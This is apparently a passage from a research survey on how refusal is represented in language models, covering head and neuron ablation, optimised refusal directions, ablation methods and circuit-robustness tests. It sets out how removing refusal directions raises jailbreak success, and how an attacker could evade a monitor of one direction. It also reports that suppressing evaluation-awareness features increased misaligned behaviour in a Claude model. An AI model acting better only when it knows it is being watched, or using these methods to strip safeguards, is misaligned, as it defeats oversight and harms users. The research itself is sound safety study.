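Zhou and colleagues removed heads in two ways. One sets the head's output almost to zero, as Srivastava and Panda did. The other levels the head's attention, so that it gives equal weight to every token up to that point but still writes to the stream. The table gives the rise in attack success in Llama-2, in percentage points, averaged over removals of one to five heads:

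| Heads chosen for | Method | MaliciousInstruct prompts | JailbreakBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole set | Levelled attention | 68 | 63 |
| The whole set | Output near zero | 2 | 0 |
| Each request | Levelled attention | 46 | 50 |
| Each request | Output near zero | 22 | 30 |

Reducing the output of heads chosen across a whole set to almost zero had almost no effect. The two studies agree on this, and most of their apparent conflict comes from comparing levelled attention with zeroing. The choice of heads still matters, since the same near-zero method raised attack success by 22 to 30 points when heads were chosen separately for each request. Vicuna fits the pattern less well. With heads chosen for the whole set, levelling did much more damage than near-zero output on JailbreakBench (33 points against 8) but slightly less on MaliciousInstruct (11 against 13).

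Zhou and colleagues argue that a levelled head can no longer pick out the harmful content of a request. But a zeroed head cannot pass that content on either, so losing it does not explain why levelling does so much more damage than zeroing. A levelled head also writes an average over all tokens into the stream. Suppose a head normally gives 95% of its attention to a starting token with value 0 and spreads the rest over ten words with value 2. Its output is 0.1. Zeroing changes the output by only 0.1, but levelling raises it to about 1.8. Li and Janson call such false information spoofing. The most important head in Llama-2 is in layer 2, so 29 later layers can respond to the false information it writes.

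This explanation is plausible but unproven. Zhou and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each method and the two top-ten lists barely overlapped, so the rows of the table probably involve different heads. A fair comparison would zero, level and mean-ablate the same heads in the same model. Srivastava and Panda leave mean ablation to future work.

Srivastava and Panda also found that misdirecting attention in the layers with the highest-scoring heads considerably weakened refusal in two of the three models, so a model that still refuses after a component is removed is not necessarily safe.

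### Neurons that control the wording of a refusal

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B, which has 350,208 MLP neurons. Their measure was the refusal gap, the average logit of typical refusal openings ("Sorry") minus that of typical compliant ones ("Sure"). They ran 16 harmful prompts, each in its original form $x$ and in a copy $\tilde x$ with the spelling of key words altered, and scored every neuron $n$ by

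$$I_n = c_n\,\big(a_n(\tilde x) - a_n(x)\big)$$

Here $a_n$ is the neuron's activation, and $c_n$ is the direct effect of one unit of activation on the gap. A neuron ranks highly only if it both responds to the altered word and affects how the reply begins.

The 50 highest-ranked neurons all lie in the last seven of the 36 layers. Of these, 22 promote refusal openings and 28 suppress compliant ones. Zeroing all 50 reduced the gap by 64%, while zeroing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. On 200 new HarmBench prompts, the reduction was 56.6%. When Liu and colleagues copied the neurons' activity from harmful prompts into six harmless ones, the model refused all six.

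Removing the 50 neurons rarely made the model comply with harmful requests, even though they look like the refusal mechanism by this measure. Liu and colleagues collected the modified model's replies to 520 requests from AdvBench, another set of harmful prompts. About 80% of the replies changed form. In 57% of cases, a stock refusal became a warning that the request was illegal and unethical, often followed by the legal consequences. Another 18% became ambiguous. Only three replies complied, and all three included disclaimers.

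Liu and colleagues describe three regimes, which appear as they remove more neurons:

- **Stock refusals:** the intact model declines in a fixed form of words. Removing the 50 neurons ends this.
- **Harm warnings:** with 50 to 200 neurons removed, the model says that the request is dangerous or illegal. Such warnings still appeared after 500 removals.
- **Factual objections:** beyond 200 removals, the model also argues against the premise of the request. No removal they tried put an end to this.

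Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training added a thin layer of refusal phrases on top of knowledge about harm from earlier training. The replies fit that account, but the evidence for where that knowledge is located is indirect. They infer that it travels through attention and the residual stream because it survived the removal of MLP neurons.

Another result in the same paper seems to contradict the 0.6% compliance rate on AdvBench. The model had refused 14 of the original 16 prompts, and removing the same 50 neurons turned 12 of those refusals (86%) into "compliance". The paper does not reconcile the two figures. The 12 replies were cut off at 60 tokens, and the scoring may have counted any reply without a refusal as compliance, even if it warned of harm. Removing 1,000 neurons eliminated all 14 refusals, so the claim that the deeper regimes cannot be removed needs a test with longer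 replies and a judge of harmful content.

A list of refusal phrases can overcount or undercount successful attacks. A list with only phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" counts a harm warning as a successful attack. Zhou and colleagues' list also includes "illegal", "unethical", "harmful" and "However", so it counts the same warning as a refusal. Their large effects are therefore unlikely to come from stock refusals turning into warnings, but their list would also count a harmful reply with a disclaimer as a refusal. In the vision-language study with three rounds of removal, Qwen3.5-9B showed the same gap between wording and content as Qwen3-4B.

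Removing the refusal direction does more than change the wording. The HarmBench classifier, which checks for harmful content, found it in 61% to 80% of replies generated without a system prompt. One likely reason for the difference from the 50 neurons is that the projection removes the direction at every layer, while the neurons act in the last seven, where whether the model will help may already be determined. The comparison is loose, because Qwen3-4B was not among the 13 models in the direction study.

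The neurons' role also varies between models and topics. Removing 50 neurons reduced the refusal gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Removing 1,000 neurons from Llama-3.2-3B ended all 12 refusals, but about half of the replies were garbled. Qwen3-4B relied on a partly different set of neurons for requests about suicide. Removing the 50 general neurons changed its reply from ambiguous to a clear refusal on 7 of the 17 suicide prompts, so a component that supports refusal on average can weaken it on a particular topic.

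### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Researchers can also use removal to test whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that evaluated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to this recognition. If they were, suppressing it should make the model deceive more often.

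Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activations to suppress directions related to testing. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, they found these directions by using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, and by comparing prompts that present a scenario as real with prompts that present it as fiction. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the steered model mentioned being tested much less often, and that misaligned behaviour increased in some cases.

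This is evidence that some of the good behaviour depended on the suppressed features, but those features may do more than recognise tests. One of them represented "fake or suspicious content", which would also help the model spot a real fraud, so suppressing it could make the model less wary in general. Steering with equal strength along unrelated directions controls for general disturbance, but not for a loss of wariness.

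A model may also still be aware that it is being tested even if it says so less often. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 did not always say when it was aware of being evaluated. In Claude Sonnet 5, internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, though Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

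## Searching by gradient for further refusal directions

Researchers computed candidates for the original refusal direction as the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests, and tested them only afterwards. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) first specified what a refusal direction should do, then used an optimiser to search for directions that do it. Such a search can return many directions, which started a dispute over whether refusal depends on one direction or several.

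### What the search optimises

Wollschläger and colleagues require a refusal direction to have two properties. Monotonic scaling means that adding more of the direction to the residual stream makes refusal more likely, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. Surgical ablation means that projecting the direction out makes the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless requests.

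The search starts from a random direction and does not change the model's weights. At each step, the algorithm runs the model on a batch of prompts and computes a loss, a number that falls as the direction comes closer to having both properties. The gradient measures how a slight change in each coordinate of the direction would affect the loss. The algorithm adjusts the direction slightly to reduce the loss, rescales it to length 1 and repeats.

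The loss has three terms. The first is low if the model answers harmful requests when the direction is projected out. The second is low if the model refuses harmless requests when the direction is added. The third is low if projecting the direction out barely changes the model's predictions on harmless requests.

In seven chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, removing the optimised direction raised attack success on JailbreakBench to within 2.3 points of the rate reached by removing the difference-in-means direction. It also did less damage elsewhere, as the drop in TruthfulQA score was about 40% smaller on average. Some of the damage in the original experiment therefore came from how the direction was computed rather than from the loss of refusal.

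A direction can trigger refusals even if refusals do not depend on it, so the loss terms for these two effects are not interchangeable. When Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction for Llama-3-8B only to cause refusals, removing it gave an attack success rate of about 20%. The rate was more than 80% when they also trained the direction so that removing it would prevent refusals.

The researchers acknowledge that the search may miss mechanisms that work differently from the original direction. Its target replies came from the same models with that direction removed or added, so it favours directions that reproduce the original's effects.

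### Cones of refusal directions

To look for whole regions of refusal directions, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised several perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$ together. These vectors span a cone, which contains every mixture with non-negative weights:

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

In two dimensions, this is the quarter-circle of directions between $b_1$ and $b_2$. The weights cannot be negative because subtracting one refusal direction from another could cancel their effects. At each step, the algorithm computes the loss for the basis vectors and for random directions between them, then makes the basis vectors perpendicular again.

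The search found cones of up to five dimensions in every model. Every direction in a cone was meant to mediate refusal, and the researchers tested this by sampling 256 random directions from each cone and removing them from the model one at a time. As the number of dimensions grew, removing more of the sampled directions had little effect, and in Gemma 2 2B performance dropped sharply at five. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported larger cones, perhaps because their residual streams have more dimensions. Causing refusals was easier than preventing them, and nearly all the sampled directions could do it even in large cones.

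A cone does not prove that the model uses more than one direction. Suppose later layers read only the direction $d = (b_1 + b_2)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between two basis vectors, and the harm signal lies entirely along $d$. Removing either basis vector halves the signal, and removing any direction between them deletes more than half. If the model needs more than half the signal to refuse, removing any direction in the cone disables refusal, even though later layers read only $d$.

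If $d$ lies in the middle of a cone with five basis vectors, removing one of them deletes only a fifth of the signal, so directions near the edge of the cone should fail first. Wollschläger and colleagues did find that the basis vectors tend to degrade first. Partial overlap with a single direction could therefore explain some of the geometry.

Another of their experiments suggests that it does not explain everything. They sampled directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the most effective one for each prompt. With few samples, this worked better than removing one optimised direction and keeping the best of the same number of randomly sampled replies. Different directions therefore seem to work on different prompts, though the advantage disappeared with more samples.

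### Perpendicular directions can still affect each other

If two directions $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, removing $v$ from the stream $h$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged:

$$r \cdot \big(h - (h \cdot v)\,v\big) = r \cdot h \qquad \text{if } r \cdot v = 0$$

This holds only at the layer where the direction is removed. Suppose the stream has a component of 1 along $v$ and 0 along $r$, and the next layer copies the first component into the second. The stream goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. If a tester removes $v$ before that layer, the layer has nothing to copy and the stream stays at $(0, 0)$, so the component along $r$ never appears.

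Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means. Removing either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Let $h^{(l)}$ be the stream at layer $l$ in the intact model, and let $h^{(l)}_{-v}$ be the stream there when $v$ is removed at every layer. The two directions are independent if, at every layer considered,

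$$\cos\big(h^{(l)}, r\big) = \cos\big(h^{(l)}_{-v}, r\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\big(h^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\big(h^{(l)}_{-r}, v\big)$$

An extra loss term penalises differences between the two sides but does not rule them out, so the directions the search finds are only approximately independent. Exact equality would be hard to reach anyway, because removing $v$ shortens the stream, which slightly raises its cosine with $r$ even if the component along $r$ stays the same.

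The researchers then searched for a series of directions, each independent of the difference in means and of every earlier direction. Removing any one of them produced clearly more harmful answers than removing a random vector, but the effect shrank for later directions. The models may contain only a few such directions, or the search may get harder as constraints accumulate. Partial overlap cannot easily explain these results, because removing a direction that overlapped with the difference in means would also weaken the difference in means.

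Wollschläger and colleagues also removed the independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. Attack success rose with each added direction and exceeded the single-direction baseline once they removed four, with smaller gains after that. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not improve attack success, so removing more directions is not enough alone. The evidence for joint removal comes from only this one small model.

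These results matter for the protection claim because, if a developer monitors the original direction, an attacker could stop some refusals by suppressing an independent one and leave the monitored signal almost unchanged. Changes to the input alone can also suppress an independent direction, which suggests that the model uses that direction when processing real prompts, rather than it being merely an artefact of editing activations.

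### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse harmless requests, such as transcribing audio they cannot hear or answering a question that lacks essential information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used the averaging recipe to find a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were nearly parallel (cosine 0.92), while those for general safety and for incomplete requests were nearly perpendicular (0.13). When the researchers re-estimated a direction from other prompts of the same kind, the cosines averaged above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences.

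These distinct directions had much the same effect when amplified. At the highest strength, adding any one of them made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the benign ones. This is weak evidence that the directions are similar, because differences between them can't show up when the model refuses almost everything.

The results at lower strengths are more informative. At a strength of 30, the direction for help with crimes made Gemma refuse 98% of the requests it should refuse and 66% of the benign ones. At a strength of 60, the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced rates of 100% and 66%. The two directions seem to produce the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals, but at different strengths. The refusals differed mainly in wording, with the second direction making Gemma cite its own limitations. The pattern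 has exceptions. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests barely changed either refusal rate.

The differences were larger when Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction and tested each model on prompts that the intact Gemma had refused. Gemma then refused at most 15% of the prompts in any safety-related category, but 34% to 45% in the four non-safety categories. Joad and colleagues summarise the remaining refusal rate in the non-safety categories as roughly 30% to 50% across the three models, although the rates for Llama and Qwen ranged from 11% to 49%. The results for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because the prompts were chosen for Gemma's refusals. Llama also still refused 43% of the prompts in one safety category.

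Removing the safety direction therefore leaves some refusals in place. But it also ended more than half of Gemma's non-safety refusals, so the different kinds share a large component. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find further signs of this shared component. In each of three layers of Gemma, 878 to 893 of the 1,000 features most associated with each kind of refusal were the same for all 11 kinds. A list that long probably includes many features with only a weak link to refusal, which may inflate the overlap.

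The researchers also removed each of the 11 directions separately and tested the model on the same prompts each time. In Gemma, removing any one direction ended at most about 14% of refusals, although adding any one could cause refusals. A poorly estimated direction could also end few refusals when removed, so this result doesn't establish that refusal is spread over many directions. Removing the general safety direction ended 1.8% of refusals, while removing another direction, estimated from the same dataset and the same number of prompts, ended 75.8%.

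Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, also found that the number of directions needed to control refusal depends on the kind of refusal. They call a behaviour $t$-dimensional if control over it improves as directions are added, up to $t$, and then levels off. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests. Several distinct directions worked about equally well, so a model can have more than one such direction even when one is enough.

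Wang and colleagues also told the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Even five directions did not reliably control this behaviour. The result may reflect instruction-following as much as refusal, because the instruction stayed in the prompt. By default, the researchers removed directions only in the middle third of the layers, so later layers could have picked up the instruction again.

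### One, three and five directions

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, compared the removal of one, three and five directions. The method trains a classifier to separate harmful from harmless activations and finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. These are the attack success rates on harmful requests, with the cone search of Wollschläger and colleagues for comparison:

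| Model | Difference in means (1 direction) | Cone search (1 / 3 / 5 directions) | Winninger's method (1 / 3 / 5 directions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 67% / 72% / 72% | 77% / 75% / 96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80% | 76% / 78% / 79% | 73% / 72% / 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51% | 52% / 56% / 56% | 52% / 83% / 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 23% / 28% / 34% | 20% / 62% / 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6% | not tested | 6% / 17% / 19% |

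As a control, Winninger removed one, three and five random directions. This reduced refusal only in the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, where attack success rose from 22% to 45%. Some of the effect of removing refusal directions from that model may therefore come from disturbing the model in general. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, removing up to ten random directions changed nothing, though random directions are a weak control.

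Winninger suggests that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions. The Qwen3 results fit this idea, but size cannot fully explain them, because Wollschläger and colleagues reached about 76% in Qwen2.5-14B by removing one direction. Removing five directions from Qwen3-14B achieved only 19%, and the model's general knowledge score also fell, which Winninger could not explain.

The additional directions differed from the first. Removing them was much less effective if the first stayed in place. Adding the second direction to Qwen3-8B caused some refusals but soon produced nonsense, and adding the third, fourth or fifth had little or no effect. These directions do not meet Wollschläger and colleagues' definition, which also requires a refusal direction to cause refusals when added.

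Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) argue in *SOM Directions are Better than One* that requiring refusal directions to be perpendicular may leave out useful ones. They removed two to seven closely related directions together. In Llama-3-8B, removing their best set gave an attack success rate of 88%, compared with 15% for the difference-in-means direction and 32% for a gradient-optimised direction.

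This comparison favours the larger sets, because Piras and colleagues chose them by testing up to 512 combinations on validation prompts and did no such search for the single direction. The baseline also varies between studies. Wollschläger and colleagues measured about 80% for the difference in means in the same model, using different prompts and a different judge. The apparent benefit of more directions therefore depends heavily on how well the tester chose and measured the first one.

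A failed removal leaves the same uncertainty. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested three directions in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Removing one ended 4% of refusals and left the replies coherent, and removing another ended none. Removing the third ended 88%, but only by making the model write nonsense. The paper concludes that refusal is distributed in this model, but it tested only three estimated directions, and an optimiser might find one that works.

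*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that newer models do not consistently resist this kind of removal better than older ones. The results varied with the model family and the removal method.

### Are the extra directions backups?

It is tempting to conclude that a model with many refusal directions has many backup pathways. The opposite may be true. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the signal along two directions, both equal to 1 on a harmful request and 0 after removal. Three simple models give these refusal rates:

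| Structure | Log-odds of refusal | Intact | One direction removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | $-3 + 6\min(a, b)$ | 95.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Additive | $-3 + 3a + 3b$ | 95.3% | 50% | 4.7% |
| Either enough | $-3 + 6\min(1, a + b)$ | 95.3% | 95.3% | 4.7% |

Only the last model has a backup. In the first, each direction is a blocking set on its own, so a second direction gives an attacker another way to disable refusal. The cones resemble the first model, since removing a single direction is often enough to stop most refusals even though the perpendicular directions remain. Finding more such directions is evidence of more single points of failure, which is one reason to deliberately train redundancy into a model.

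The independent directions in Gemma 2 2B look more like the additive case, because removing each one alone has some effect and removing them together has more. Qwen3-8B is the best candidate for having a backup. Removing its first direction gave an attack success rate of 20% and removing all five gave 73%, but removing the other four had much less effect while the first was in place.

Parts with additive effects could also produce that pattern. As in the earlier toy model with additive detectors, the refusal rate starts near 100% and the first removal barely lowers it, so the second seems far more powerful. To tell the two cases apart, a tester would need to measure the log-odds of refusal after removing the first direction alone, the others alone, and all of them together.

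## Worst-case inputs and worst-case replacement values

In the gradient searches for refusal directions, testers looked for the most effective part to remove. A tester can also choose the part in advance and search over prompts, or over the values that replace the part when it is removed. The model's weights stay fixed in all of these tests.

### A million pairs of prompts

In 2024, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* applied this idea to three published circuits. Two are from GPT-2 small. One of these, the IOI circuit, completes names, and the other finishes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third circuit is from a four-layer model and predicts the next parameter name in Python documentation. For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts, then paired every ordinary prompt with every replacement prompt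 to get a million pairs. For each pair, the circuit processed the ordinary prompt while every connection outside it carried activity from the replacement prompt.

They compared the circuit with the full model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the full model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the circuit gives it $q_i$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is 0 if the model and the circuit give the same probabilities. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1. A circuit that gives each name 0.5 has a divergence of $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 = 0.37$, and one that reverses the two probabilities has a divergence of 1.76. If the model gives one word a probability of 1, the divergence is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the circuit gives that word.

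The last two columns of the table come from a rerun with stricter pairs, in which the replacement prompt kept most of the original wording, as in the studies that first described the circuits:

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Mean, strict pairs | Maximum, strict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names (IOI) | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
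| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

With free pairing, the IOI circuit is the worst of the three. If the full model is certain of a word, a divergence of 14.64 means the circuit gives that word a probability of about one in 2.3 million. In the worst pair, the prompt was about Tiffany and Sean and ended "Sean gave a basketball to". The full model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them".

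The year circuit did best, and its failures come from pairs of prompts that allow very different ranges of years. A prompt with the year 1694 allows very few later years in the same century, while a replacement prompt with a year ending in 01 allows almost all of them. Even in the ten worst pairs, the circuit's top answer matched the model's.

Strict pairing reduced the mean divergence of the IOI circuit from 5.15 to 0.59, so most of the average failure came from the replacement values. It also changed the ranking, giving the documentation circuit the largest maximum. The researchers defend free pairing by arguing that the published explanation of the IOI circuit does not depend on the place or the object in the sentence, so changing them should not hurt the circuit's performance. That is reasonable if the aim is to test the explanation. But extreme cases remained even under strict pairing.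 The worst IOI pair was still 15.5 standard deviations above the mean, and in some of the worst pairs the circuit confidently repeated the wrong name.

Many of the worst IOI prompts involve a kiss or a necklace. The researchers speculate that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but active in romantic ones. The prompts included only eight objects, and the worst pair involved a basketball, so this is only a hypothesis to test.

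This search samples prompts rather than optimising them, so the largest divergence it finds is only a lower bound on the true worst case. Sampling can give a guarantee about percentiles. For example, the sixth-largest of 1,049 independent samples has a 95% probability of being at or above the true 99th percentile. The million pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts of each kind, so they provide much less evidence than a million independent samples would. But a bound on the 99th percentile does not limit how bad the remaining 1% of cases can be, and those are the cases an attacker would look for.

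### The least damaging constant

Since replacement values matter so much, a tester may want to optimise them. Li and Janson do this with optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that leaves the model closest to its normal behaviour. If $M(x)$ is the intact model's output and $L$ is a loss such as the KL divergence, the constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; L\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

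No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than replacing the component's output with the best constant, $a^*$. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the output is replaced with the constant $a$, so that $a^*$ minimises $g$. Zero ablation has a loss of $g(0)$ and mean ablation has a loss of $g(\bar a)$, and neither can be below $g(a^*)$. Resample ablation draws a random value that does not depend on the prompt, so its expected loss is an average of $g$ over the values drawn, which cannot be below $g(a^*)$ either. The proof fails if the replacement depends on the prompt, because the replacement could then carry some of the information that the ablation is supposed to delete.

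The toy model with two harm detectors shows what the optimisation does. Suppose half the prompts are harmful, and the tester replaces the outputs of both detectors:

| Replacement | $a + b$ | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 1.36 |
| Mean | 1 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 1.36 |
| Optimal | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

A constant carries no information about which prompts are harmful. The optimal constant leaves the model uncertain, and the remaining loss of 0.50 comes from deleting that information. Zero ablation makes every prompt look harmless to the model, while mean ablation makes every prompt look harmful. Either method adds a further loss of 0.86 because it gives the model false information, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing.

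Spoofing seems to cause most of the ablation loss in real models too. Li and Janson ablated heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. An ordinary ablation can therefore greatly exaggerate how much a model depends on a component.

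In practice, Li and Janson search for the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean, so they may not reach the true minimum. The method also becomes too slow for larger models, according to *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares methods for finding circuits. *MIB* used constants optimised separately from the circuits. The resulting circuits scored about the same as those found with mean ablation, and worse than those found by swapping in activity from paired prompts. The second comparison favours paired prompts, because the benchmark also used them to score the circuits.

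### Which way to optimise

The removal claim and the protection claim need searches in opposite directions:

| Claim | What the tester replaces | Value to search for | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The component's output | The one that best preserves refusal | The model still refuses harmful requests selectively |
| Protection | The outputs of other parts | The one that most damages refusal | The model stops refusing |

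Optimal ablation of a safety component therefore tests the removal claim. If the model complies with harmful requests even with the best constant, the claim holds for every constant. The prompts must again include harmless requests. Otherwise, a constant that makes the model refuse everything, as mean ablation does in the toy model, would seem to have restored the behaviour.

To test the protection claim, the tester keeps the component and looks for the most damaging replacement values for the other parts. Optimal ablation is the wrong method for those parts because it would choose the values least likely to expose a weakness. The million pairs of prompts approximate the right test by sampling, with the whole circuit as the protected component. The circuit stays intact only in that its weights don't change, since its parts still receive altered inputs from outside.

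### Certifying a whole range of values

Testing only a sample of replacement values can miss a damaging one. Suppose a part outside the circuit outputs a number $u$ between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5, and shifts the final score by $50\max(0,\, u - 0.9)$. Zero ablation ($u = 0$) and mean ablation ($u = 0.5$) both give a shift of 0, but setting $u = 1$ gives a shift of 5.

Hadad and colleagues test the entire range at once. Let $f(x)$ be the full network's output on a reference input $x$, and let $f_C(x \mid \alpha)$ be the output when the circuit processes $x$ and everything outside it takes the values $\alpha$. The circuit is patching-robust if

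$$\|f_C(x \mid \alpha) - f(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in \mathcal{H}(Z)$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted error and $Z$ is a continuous region of inputs, such as all images that differ slightly from a given one. The set $\mathcal{H}(Z)$ contains the values that the outside parts can have when the input is in $Z$, so the test excludes values that no input in $Z$ could produce.

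To check the condition, Hadad and colleagues join two networks. The full network processes an input $z$ that can be anywhere in $Z$. A copy of the circuit processes $x$, taking the outputs of any outside parts it needs from the full network. A program called a verifier calculates limits that enclose every output the copy could produce as $z$ varies. If these limits are within $\delta$ of $f(x)$, the circuit is robust to every replacement value in the range. The limits can be wider than the true range of outputs, so a circuit that the verifier can't certify may still be robust.

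They built circuits by starting with the whole network and deleting one part at a time, keeping a deletion only if the circuit still passed the test. For comparison, they built others in the same way but tested them only with zero or mean patching (their term for ablation of everything outside the circuit). The networks were small image classifiers or similar vision models:

| Images | Zero patching: robust | Mean patching: robust | Certified: robust | Average time, certified |
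|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 90 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% | 3 minutes |

The 100% is guaranteed because the method keeps only circuits that pass. Between about a third and two thirds of the ordinary circuits held over the whole range of replacement values. The certified circuits were about the same size as the ordinary ones, so robustness did not require keeping many more parts. In a similar experiment that varied the input instead of the replacement values, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the ordinary circuits were robust.

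The ordinary methods took less than a second, while certification took up to 90 minutes on networks far smaller than any current language model. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. A tester studying refusal in a chat model therefore has to rely on searches that can find a failure but cannot prove that none exists.

### A search can create the route it finds

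The main objection to strong searches is that they may succeed through a mechanism the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can happen when an intervention swaps activity along one direction between two prompts.

Their toy network turns a number $x$ into three hidden units, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third unit carries the signal. The first unit is disconnected: it varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second is dormant: it is always 0, but would change the output if it weren't. Suppose a tester runs the network on 1 and swaps in activity from a run on 5:

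| Swapped direction | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0, 1)$, the normal route | $(1, 0, 5)$ | 5 |
| $(1, 0, 0)$, disconnected | $(5, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| $(0, 1, 0)$, dormant | $(1, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, both together | $(3, 2, 1)$ | 5 |

Swapping along the combined direction changes the output exactly as the normal route would. The disconnected unit's value differs between the two runs, and the swap adds half of that difference to the dormant unit, which affects the output. The third unit still carries the original 1. A tester who saw only the output might conclude that the network represents its input along the combined direction.

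Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name are in layers 7 and 8. The MLP layer in layer 8 lies between them and the name movers but contributes almost nothing to the IOI task. The researchers used gradients to find a direction whose swap would make the model prefer the wrong name, then measured how far the swap reduced the logit difference. They repeated the search in the residual stream, where the signal has to pass:

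| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The optimised direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activity at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

(A reduction of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three name movers don't read it.)

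In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on activity that cannot influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole layer slightly helped the model. Directions that include such activity are easy to find because the layer compresses 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions disconnected from the output. The strongest evidence is that when the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers as a control, the search found a direction with an even larger effect, so its success did not depend on anything the layer had learned.

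Another possible reading is that the MLP layer contains two real signals that normally cancel, and the swap separates them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because their argument predicts such a direction in almost any MLP layer between two communicating parts, and it would be surprising if all of those layers contributed to the task.

Optimal ablation is open to the same objection, since its constant may be a value the component never takes. Li and Janson concede that the method may elicit mechanisms the model did not use before, but they think this is unlikely for complex tasks because dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. The backup heads in GPT-2 small make that argument less convincing, and the random-weight control shows that a usable route can exist even if the model used no capacity to learn it.

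If a tester removes a refusal component and a search over activations restores refusal, the claim that the behaviour was removed is false for the set of activations searched. This holds whether the search used an existing route or created a new one, because anyone who can make the same change can restore the behaviour. The result does not show that the model already had a backup. Makelov and colleagues make a similar distinction about editing a stored fact by changing a layer's weights. Such an edit may legitimately work through a dormant route, but its success is not evidence that the layer stored the fact.

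### The reply

Several of the researchers who developed the search method rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard the new directions as discoveries about how networks distribute information. They make three main criticisms.

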